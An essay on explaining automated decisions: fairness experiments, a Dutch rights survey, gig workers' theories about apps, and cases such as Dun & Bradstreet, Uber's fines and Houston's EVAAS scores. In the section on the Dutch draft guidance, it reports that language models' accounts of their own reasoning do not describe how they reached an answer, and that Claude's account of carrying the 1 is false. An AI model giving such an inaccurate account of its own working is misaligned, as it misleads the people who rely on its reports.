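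In one online experiment, 325 people each saw a single style of explanation, or none, across 12 cases. The style significantly affected only whether people thought the factors were appropriate and, for loans, whether they thought the process was fair. In another experiment, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, and they rated decisions explained by a similar case as less fair than those explained by what would have changed the result. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style stop noticing it and pay attention to the facts of the case. A refused applicant usually gets only one explanation, so the first experiment is closer to their situation unless they apply to several lenders.

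The researchers also asked 19 people in a laboratory to think aloud. Some disliked any judgement based on other people's records, and one called it "reducing a human being to a percentage". Another complained that customers could not act on figures for how many women had had their accounts frozen. A third approved of refusing a man a loan while telling him that a smaller one would have succeeded. Like Müller, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people need a justification as well as an explanation. Many of the laboratory comments fit that view, because the participants were disputing whether a factor should count, not whether it did.

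People who felt they understood a process were also more likely to think the outcome was deserved (a correlation of 0.36), which Binns and colleagues had not expected. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) also reports that participants often equated understandable decisions with fair ones. This inference is risky because a bank can state an unfair rule clearly. Binns and colleagues invented the explanations, with no model behind them, so they could not test whether their participants' sense of fairness was accurate.

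### Whether people notice an unfair decision

In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), about 200 participants read about an AI system's decision on a job applicant. Those given an openly discriminatory explanation thought the decision more unfair than those told it was based on experience or given no explanation. The paper notes that fear of prosecution would keep employers from giving such an explanation.

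*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of experiments, describes a 2019 study in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that an algorithm had divided something unevenly, and raised it when they showed an equal division. So people can respond to what an explanation says, not just to being given one.

In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 800 people to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. They put themselves in the place of a real woman from a set of German credit records. The model refused her but would have accepted her if she had been a man. Half the participants read that the algorithm used gender, though a bank's explanation will rarely be so revealing. For the other half, he removed gender from both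 the model and the description.

Each half contained four groups of 100. One group got no explanation. Another saw a simple model's full table of points for each answer, and a third saw a chart of Shapley values from a neural network. The last group read two counterfactuals: the bank would have lent the money if the applicant had asked for between €3,000 and €4,000, or had agreed to repay within 12 months. The participants could then comment freely, and John-Mathews counted the critical comments.

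| Explanation | Critical comments, model used gender | Critical comments, model did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | about 50% |
| Points table | 51% | 35% |
| Shapley values | 55% | 44% |
| Counterfactuals | 38% | 39% |

(The figure of about 50 per cent follows from the rate of 46 per cent for all 800 people.)

People who read the counterfactuals criticised the sexist model no more than the other one. They also criticised it less than people who got no explanation (p = 0.016), although both groups had read that it used gender. The counterfactuals seem to have drawn their attention to what they could change and away from what was wrong with the model. John-Mathews concludes that if a bank tests explanations on customers and keeps the one that provokes the least criticism, it may hide discrimination without meaning to. A court that chose the explanations that most reduced people's intention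 to appeal would run the same risk.

The result depends on which counterfactuals the applicant gets. John-Mathews included only changes an applicant could make, as a bank trying to be helpful might. "You would have got the loan if you were a man" would have exposed the problem at once.

The evidence that other explanations exposed the sexism is weaker. John-Mathews credits only the Shapley values with exposing it, because ratings of fairness and trust fell significantly in that group. But the critical comments differed significantly between the two models only for the points table (p = 0.02), and that table contained a mistake. It listed the applicant's total as 201 points, when she needed more than 210, but in the version with gender, the points for her answers add up to 243. By the bank's published rule, she should have got the loan. Men received only two points more than women, so gender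 would not have changed the decision with either total. John-Mathews does not say whether any participant checked the sum. The error would have given them by far the best ground for an appeal.

Responses also differed by education. Among people who saw the points table or the Shapley values, 62 per cent of graduates made critical comments about the sexist model's decision and 46 per cent about the other model's. For people without higher education, the shares were 40 and 31 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Their criticisms more often rejected the whole idea of such a decision than graduates' did, for example by saying that it should be "more humane", and less often disputed how the algorithm had worked. An official can dismiss such complaints more easily because they identify no error.

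People can miss discrimination even when they see several decisions. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model's predictions of whether eight candidates would pass the American bar exam. The model predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Of the 28 participants who saw little besides each candidate's profile and the prediction, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so when they also saw accurate but irrelevant details, such as the model's overall accuracy of 93.7 per cent. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right more often, 94.8 per cent of the time. No participant worked out that the model used only race and gender.

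Discrimination is even harder to see when a model uses a feature that stands in for gender or race. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that people who generally trust AI were less likely to think a model unfair when its bias was indirect, though they noticed direct bias as readily as anyone else.

### When people have something to lose

People's views of fairness also depend on whether the result favours them. Pfeuffer, a psychologist, reports an online experiment in which 929 people considered AI systems that allocated resources. The experiment varied how transparent each system was and whether the result was favourable. A favourable result was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness, trust and acceptance.

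*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) made the decision more personal by telling online workers that an algorithm had examined their record of past tasks, though the decisions were random. Workers rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than that of reading that the algorithm was heavily biased against certain groups. Fairness ratings from a lender's satisfied customers are therefore poor evidence of how its model treats the people it refuses.

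René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) is a rare experiment with people whom a system had actually judged. He studied 103 students on an online course who had marked one another's work, with an algorithm adjusting the marks. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it calculated grades. Giving them still more detail reduced their trust again. Explanation did not affect the trust of students who got the grade they expected. The result is consistent with the Dublin study's finding that explanation can soften disappointment, but it does not show whether the disappointed students had a justified complaint.

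### Knowing that there is something to challenge

Participants in experiments are told that a system has judged them, but people outside the laboratory often have to find this out for themselves. Surveys can measure how many do. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a survey that the research firm Invior had conducted a year earlier. PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, reports that Invior invited 10,000 members of a citizens' panel and received 1,480 complete responses.

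The survey described six situations and asked how likely it was that algorithms processing personal data were behind them. For advertisements that follow someone around after visits to party-supply websites, 87 per cent of respondents thought it probable. Only 39 per cent thought so for repeated rejections by large employers, and 36 per cent for a home-seeker who is never invited to a viewing. The last example was the real case of a man named Jason, whom software was screening out because it calculated his income incorrectly. He discovered this by asking for his data, which someone who did not suspect software would have had no reason to do.

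European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when an automated system alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. In the survey, 37 per cent did not know they had this right, while 89 per cent knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data.

Real knowledge of the right may be lower than the remaining 63 per cent suggests. The survey's list of rights included a false one, "the right not to be treated by a computer", and 37 per cent believed they had it. Suppose people who do not know about the right to human intervention also claim to know it 37 per cent of the time. If k is the share who really know, then

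0.63 = k + (1 − k) × 0.37

which gives k ≈ 0.41. This is probably too pessimistic, because the false right resembles the real one, and some people who chose it may have had roughly the right idea.

Nineteen per cent of respondents said that an organisation had made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain why. The question did not establish whether a computer was involved. Of these people, 44 per cent complained to the organisation, 5 per cent went to the authority, and 39 per cent did not complain. Among those who did not complain, 31 per cent did not know that they could, and 27 per cent did not know where or how. These two percentages are based on only about 110 people. In discussion groups, people also doubted that anyone would believe them.

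The stated margin of error of 2.5 percentage points covers random sampling error for the sample as a whole, but not any bias caused by the 85 per cent who did not respond. Invior weighted the answers by age and gender, but people who join a citizens' panel and finish a questionnaire about algorithms may still know more about their rights than other people do.

### The theories workers form about an algorithm

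Unlike loan applicants, drivers and couriers who work through an app are judged by a system many times a day. They know the system is there and can watch how it responds. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, a nine-month study of Uber drivers, concluded that the company controls their work largely by knowing much more than they do. Drivers try to close the gap by forming their own theories. According to research cited in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), they also use online forums to work out how the app allocates jobs.

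Möhlmann, Alves de Lima Salge and Marabelli (2023), in *Algorithm Sensemaking*, divide this process into enactment, selection and retention, terms from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. Roughly, people act and see the result, choose an interpretation, and keep it for next time. For example, a driver might decline two cheap trips, get a better offer, conclude that refusing cheap trips brings good ones, and keep doing it. She may be right, but the better offer may have come because demand rose. Unlike a researcher who can rerun a model, she can't replay the evening and accept the cheap trips to find out. Other drivers' experiences help only if those drivers report their failures as well as successes.

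Couriers also try to predict how customers watching them on the app will judge them. For *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), Meng, Shi and colleagues interviewed 17 couriers and 23 customers of Chinese food delivery platforms. Customers can follow a courier on a live map with an estimated arrival time, but they usually can't see that a restaurant is late, that the platform has given the courier several orders at once, or that a building is hard to enter. When the dot on the map stops moving, they often assume the courier is being lazy. Couriers expect this and sometimes choose a route that will look right on the map over a more practical one.

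Interviews like these can reveal a consequence that no questionnaire had covered, and why it makes sense to the people involved. They cannot show how common it is, particularly with 17 couriers recruited through social media, or whether the detours prevent complaints. Xu and Grant are developing a questionnaire to measure how much effort workers put into making sense of an algorithm. It could show how widespread such efforts are, but checking whether the workers' theories are correct would require the platform's actual rules or a controlled test.

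Even a worker's correct theory of how an algorithm works may become outdated. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, interviewed 37 managers of food and grocery delivery platforms and found that platforms notice workers' tactics, interpret them and respond. They ask whether workers who resist an algorithm may unintentionally strengthen it. A driver who finds a loophole therefore has a reason to keep it to herself, which makes it harder for drivers to test their theories together.

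Meng and colleagues want platforms to take over more of the work of explaining delays, since the platforms have information that the map doesn't show. The customer needs this explanation more than the courier, who is the one being judged. A courier waiting outside a kitchen already knows why he has stopped, so it would help him more if the app told the customer.

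## What people obtain when they demand an explanation

A courier who cannot work out why an app treats him as it does can ask the company, and in some cases European law requires the company to answer. Court and regulatory files show what people received when they insisted, how long it took, and whether it helped.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as unable to pay. The woman, whom the court papers call CK, wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments, had produced the rating. Her case eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets out the history.

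CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. When an organisation decides something important about a person by automated means alone, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had told her enough. It had sent her a score and stated that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

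In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not explain the score. The decision became final, but the company sent CK nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act because it thought the company had already done its duty. CK then took the council to court.

By now there was a second puzzle. The score that the company had sent CK indicated very good credit, while the assessment used by the phone operator had her failing to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed:

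- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that produced the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the company calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Without it, she could not have checked whether the company really used the formula.

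The Vienna court doubted whether the GDPR required all this, and it asked the CJEU in February 2022. The CJEU suspended the case for 14 months while it decided a related one about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled in CK's case on 27 February 2025. By then, 64 months had passed since the decision CK was trying to enforce, and her phone contract would have cost about €640 over that time.

### What the company has to explain

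The CJEU held that CK could require the company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula or algorithm by itself nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of the calculations does not excuse the company from explaining them. If the Vienna court confirmed that the two results differed, the company would also have to explain why.

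The ruling settled an old dispute among lawyers. The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the interpretation of an EU law. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that Article 15 therefore required only general information about how a system works. In *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg* (2025), Ljubiša Metikoš, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, points out that the CJEU rejected this reading. The court reasoned that people must understand the reasons for a decision to properly exercise their GDPR right to contest it.

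The CJEU added that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result. Wachter had proposed such counterfactual explanations with other colleagues in the same year. But several counterfactuals can be true of one refusal, so the company could still choose the least embarrassing. For example, it might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at another address, without mentioning that she would also have passed if she had been a man.

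Metikoš objects more broadly in *A Procedural Sedative* (2025) that companies will write the explanations themselves, and that their interest is in calming people down rather than helping them object. He thinks the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. This goes too far as a description of the law, because the words "actually applied" rule out a false account. In practice, though, CK would have trouble telling a false account from a true one, because the CJEU did not give her the expert's list of comparison scores, which she could have used to test the account.

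Metikoš also reads the ruling as denying technical information, such as the formula, to people who ask for an explanation. The judgment is less clear than that, because it establishes that a formula is not enough, not that a company never has to supply one. But the CJEU cited official guidance that companies need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm, so a company that refuses has a good argument. Metikoš wants the formula disclosed because a computer scientist working for CK could use it even if CK could not, and that reason seems right on either reading.

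### When the company pleads a trade secret

In EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known in its field, has commercial value because it is secret, and is protected by reasonable steps its holder takes to keep it secret. A credit-scoring formula can easily qualify. As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to their data whenever access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

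A company that claims a trade secret must now hand the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might.

The procedure could partly make up for CK's inability to check the explanation she receives. A judge who has the formula can check whether the explanation matches it, even if CK never sees the formula. This works only if the judge or someone advising the court understands the formula, and if CK trusts a check she could not watch.

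Within two months of the ruling, Metikoš wrote that he feared companies would use the procedure to delay, because the authorities and courts are already overloaded. This was a prediction based on incentives rather than a finding about what companies had done. He observes that companies used to claim trade secrecy often in such cases but seldom won. Twitter, Uber and the taxi platform Ola all tried it before Dutch courts and lost. The online bank Bunq succeeded with a different argument in 2024, when a court in The Hague accepted that it could withhold an explanation because customers might use it to get round its fraud detection. If companies can now send every disputed explanation to an authority first, even a weak claim of secrecy may gain them months.

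The ruling may also have helped people who never complained. Twelve days later, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to alert its members to the judgment. A credit agency that changed its standard letter in response would help everyone who receives one, but the authority's letter is evidence only that the industry knew of the duty.

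### The Dutch draft on how to explain

The CJEU left open what a good explanation would look like. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published 31 pages of draft guidance on that question. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the authority distinguishes two explanations that an organisation must give.

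The general explanation comes before any decision, for example when someone fills in a loan application. It describes the process, the kinds of data it may use and roughly how much each factor counts. The personal explanation comes after a decision, if the person asks for it. It covers the data used about them, the weight of each factor in their case, intermediate results such as a risk category, and how these led to the outcome. The organisation normally has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complicated.

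The authority recommends presenting the personal explanation in layers to keep it readable. The first layer gives the decision, its consequences, the data that mattered most and the person's rights. She can click through to a second layer for a fuller account of how the algorithm reached its result. This is a sensible way to reconcile a short explanation with a complete one, provided that the fact she needs to contest the decision isn't left to the second layer, which few people open.

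The authority also gives advice on wording. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) quotes the authority's example of a bad explanation, which tells a loan applicant that he "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". A better one would say that the amount he asked for had the greatest effect. The authority advises organisations to avoid "may", "could" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found too vague in the case against Twitter. Such words leave a loan applicant guessing what the lender did with his file.

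The draft cites the case of a man in Finland who asked why a lender's system had automatically refused him a loan. He learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish. Unlike the counterfactuals in John-Mathews's experiment, these included facts he could not change, so they exposed the discrimination.

### Models that nobody can explain

The Dutch authority sorts models into three groups by how easily an organisation can explain them. Its example of the easiest group is a formula for house prices in Groningen:

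price = €100,000 + €5,000 × floor area in square metres

The formula puts a house of 70 square metres at €450,000, and anyone can see that one more square metre would add €5,000. Large decision trees and regression models with many variables belong to the second group, which needs extra techniques such as SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals. These sometimes help with neural networks too. But the authority cites a study that concluded that none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. Organisations may therefore have to add information of their own.

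The authority calls the third group of models opaque and knows of no technique that explains their automated decisions well enough. It tells organisations to work out before they deploy such a model whether they will be able to meet their duty to explain. It does not forbid these models outright, but if no adequate technique exists, an honest organisation would usually have to conclude that it cannot let the model decide alone.

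In the draft, the authority also rejects language models' explanations of their own answers, on the grounds that a model cannot assess its own weights or training. Its example is a model that, when asked for the square root of 9, answers "3" and adds that 3 times 3 is 9. That shows the answer is right but doesn't describe how the model found it. Claude's account of carrying the 1 when it adds two numbers has the same defect and is also false. Lindsey's experiments suggest that models can sometimes detect their own internal states, so the authority's reason may be too broad. Its conclusion is more defensible, because no experiment has shown that a model can reliably identify which fact in a file led it to refuse a claim.

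The consultation closed on 26 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation*). In a notice for a conference workshop that month, the authority promised to publish the guidance later in the year (CPDP, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*). The authority appears not to have published a final version by early October. Even the final version will only set out how the authority reads the GDPR, and a court may read it differently.

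### Who can claim a European explanation

All these duties depend on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can contest it, give their side of the case and demand that a human intervene.

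The word "solely" excludes many people. An unemployed man has no claim to an explanation under this rule if his job counsellor considers an algorithm's rating but makes the decision herself. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed this gap. Producing an automated score counts as a decision in itself if the final decision depends heavily on the score, which is why CK had a claim against the credit agency as well as the phone operator.

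Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the conditions for automated decisions as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A Dutch parliamentary document (Staten-Generaal, 2026) reports that experts it consulted objected to the procedure because some of the changes, including those to the safeguards for automated decisions, are more than technical. The changes were still proposals in May 2026, and *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a later article by the British law firm Mills & Reeve, describes Article 22 with its three original exceptions. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its own version. Companies there can also rely on their "legitimate interests", as long as they inform people and let them ask for a human review.

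The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains another right to an explanation, in Article 86. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. The organisation must explain the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human made the decision, so the job seeker with a counsellor could use Article 86 where Article 22 does not cover him.

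He may have to wait, because after the changes of 2026 the Act's requirements for these systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies, but a right concerning high-risk systems is hard to enforce before the rules on those systems take effect. Metikoš hopes that courts will eventually read Article 86 as requiring models that people can understand without a separate explanation method. That would be a bold reading, since the article mentions only explanations. If the CJEU instead interprets it as it did the GDPR, the new right would cover more decisions, but people would be no better able to check what they are told.

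### Reasons on an American refusal notice

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The same rules apply whether a person or a program made the decision, so American credit law never adopted the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues criticize.

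The lender must give the reasons that actually counted against the applicant, even if she does not see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The official commentary gives the age of a car as an example. The lender may not just write that she failed to reach the required score. But it does not have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The commentary also suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

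A lender that uses a points system can pick the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The commentary accepts at least two averages: that of applicants who only just passed, and that of all applicants. Invented figures show how much the choice can matter.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
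| Length of residence | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Payment record | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Income | 35 | 40 | 55 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls furthest short on length of residence, by 20 points, and least on income, by 5. Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest short on income, by 20, and least on residence, by 10. A lender that gave one main reason could therefore truthfully name either residence or income, depending on the comparison it chose. Shapley values also depend on the choice of baseline, but this rule is decades older than SHAP. The first comparison would serve the applicant better because it is closer to what she would have needed to pass.

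The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, applied these rules to learned models in circulars of 2022 and 2023. It took the view that a lender may not use a model's complexity as a defence for failing to give specific and accurate reasons, and that ticking the nearest reason on a standard form is not enough. The duty to give the principal reasons is in the act and the regulation, so it would remain even if the agency withdrew the circulars.

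A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a company refuses someone because of a credit report. The company must name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used, and tell the person that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. Such a notice would have told CK at the start which score the phone operator had relied on, but it would not have given her the explanation of procedure and principles that the CJEU later required. The American notice gives less information than a European explanation, but people get it without suing, and it may be enough for someone whose file contains another person's missed payment.

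### Drivers whose accounts Uber closed

In 2020 a group of drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. Uber had closed some of their accounts for alleged fraud, and they wanted to know what they were accused of doing. Uber replied that its own staff had reviewed the cases, so Article 22 did not apply. A district court agreed in 2021.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that decision for several of the drivers. Uber had not shown that its staff had played more than a symbolic part in the decisions, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions and rejected its claim of trade secrecy. The same day it ruled on related claims about how Uber and Ola set pay and profiled drivers. Metikoš notes that the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, although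 the wording of Article 15 would have allowed a wider reading. In October 2023 a judge found that Uber's disclosures still did not give two of the drivers a proper explanation and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

Meanwhile, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, had complained to a regulator in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority took charge because Uber has its base in Amsterdam. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for not properly informing drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States. In August 2026 it fined Uber another €824,990,000 for automated decisions. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, by Toby Sterling of Reuters, calls this the second-largest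 fine yet under the GDPR.

The last fine covers the years 2018 to 2022, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026). Uber's software suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and it permanently barred some of those with low ratings. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* adds that the authority requires a human review to be able to change the result, and that Uber's could not. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. Uber has since changed its practices. It has appealed the fine as disproportionate and says its policies include human reviews.

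Both groups won because Uber could not show that a person had taken any real part in the decision, not because they showed that its software had misjudged them. A better explanation of the ratings rule would have added little, since a driver can easily understand that the app excludes people whose average is too low. He needed somebody to listen when he said that passengers had marked him down for a traffic jam. Strawson would have called this the participant attitude, and the law comes close to requiring it by mandating a review that can change the result.

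The fine also does little for the complainants directly, because the money goes to the state. It works out at about €4.8 million for each of the 171 drivers, but a driver who wants compensation for lost income has to claim it separately. The authority's findings can support that claim if they are upheld on appeal.

### Teachers whose scores nobody could recompute

Public schools in Houston, Texas, used a program called EVAAS, made by the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher contributed to pupils' test results. The district could dismiss a teacher over a low score. In 2014 several teachers and their union sued. They wanted to check their scores, and argued that their jobs were property, which the US Constitution forbids public bodies to take away without due process.

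SAS treated its software as a trade secret and did not disclose it to the teachers or even to the school district. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert had much more access to the code than any teacher could have gotten, but still could not reproduce the scores.

Secrecy was only part of the difficulty. EVAAS judged teachers against one another, so each score depended on everybody's data. A much simpler rule shows the effect. Let a teacher's score be the average progress of her class minus the average over all classes:

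score = progress of her class − average progress of all classes

Suppose three classes improve by 10, 12 and 14 points. The average is 12, and the teachers score −2, 0 and 2. If the 14 was a mistake and should have been 8, the average falls to 10 and the correct scores are 0, 2 and −2. The first teacher was never below average, but she could not have discovered this from her own records, which contained no error. The district had told teachers that it would not correct individual scores, because each correction would require it to pay for a new analysis of the whole district and might change other teachers' scores.

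In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, allowed the due process claim to go to trial because he found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He rejected their other main claim, that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all, because the Constitution requires only a loose connection between a policy and its aim. He also reasoned that protecting the teachers' rights did not require SAS to reveal its secrets. The proper remedy, in his view, was to stop the district from dismissing people on the basis of those secrets.

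The district settled in October 2017, before trial. It paid $237,000 towards legal costs and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them. The teachers had asked for the means to check their scores, which the settlement did not give them. For a teacher who had been at risk of dismissal, the protection was probably worth more than the code, but the settlement left open whether any of the scores had been wrong.

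The argument worked because the employer was a public body. The US Constitution does not require private schools or banks to provide due process, so a borrower who was refused a loan could not have made the same argument.

### Secrecy and complexity in the same files

In these cases the obstacle was mostly secrecy, not a model too complex for anyone to follow. The expert in CK's case asked for factors, values and intervals, which suggests the company used a table of points that it could have printed on a few pages. The rule on drivers' ratings was even simpler, although the files contain less detail about how Uber detected fraud.

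The Houston case comes closest to an opacity that disclosure would not fix. Publishing the code would have ended the secrecy, but a teacher still could not have verified a single result, because each one depended on thousands of other people's data. EVAAS was nonetheless a statistical model that specialists had designed and understood, and even a fairly simple formula can produce results that no individual can verify.

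None of the three cases involved an organisation that disclosed everything it had and still could not explain its decision, so the CJEU's statement that complexity is no excuse has not been tested in the hardest kind of case. A court can order a company to disclose a formula, but it cannot make the company explain a decision that nobody understands. It could still keep the system from being used for such decisions, as the Houston settlement did, and the Dutch draft suggests a similar approach for opaque models.

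A trade secrecy claim may hide this kind of ignorance, because a company that doesn't disclose its model never has to admit that its own engineers could not explain why a particular person was refused. Confidential disclosure to an authority would at least bring out that admission, since an official who receives a million weights will ask what they mean.

### Complaints that never become cases

People who get to court differ from the rest because they suspected that a system had judged them, could find out whom to ask, and kept going for years. Most also had help. A union backed the Houston teachers, and an association backed the French drivers. CK had a lawyer and pursued a dispute over €10 a month further than almost anyone else would have.

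In the Dutch survey of 2025, only about 14 of the roughly 280 respondents who reported an unexplained adverse decision had gone to the authority.

Complaints are nevertheless becoming more common. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* that the Dutch authority received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025. Most were about organisations that were not open about the data they held or refused to delete it. The total covers all kinds of privacy issues, so it can't show whether more people are contesting automated decisions, whether decisions have become worse, or whether people are better informed.

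Some people have too little information even to suspect a problem. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes online assessments of job applicants in which the employer sees more detailed results than the candidate. If a candidate receives a positive summary while the employer reads that she is unsuited to the job, she can hardly object to a finding she has never seen. CK was in a similar position, with a score that made the decision to refuse her look impossible, but she at least knew that the score and the decision did not match.

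The files may also mislead in the other direction. When a lender sends a clear explanation and corrects a mistake within a week, no judge hears about it, and many disputes that go badly for a company end in a private settlement. An overview of disputes before European courts and authorities, such as the thesis by Bringas (2025), can show which arguments people have used and how judges answered them. But nobody has counted the explanations that caused no dispute, so such an overview can't establish what share of all explanations are false or how often an explanation leads to a better decision.

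A data protection authority could count how many of lenders' explanations are wrong. It can demand information from any company that handles personal data, so it could pick lenders at random, collect the explanations they sent to refused applicants, and test each one by changing the data it mentions and rerunning the lender's model. The sample would include applicants who had never thought of complaining, and the count would not depend on anyone pursuing a case through the courts.
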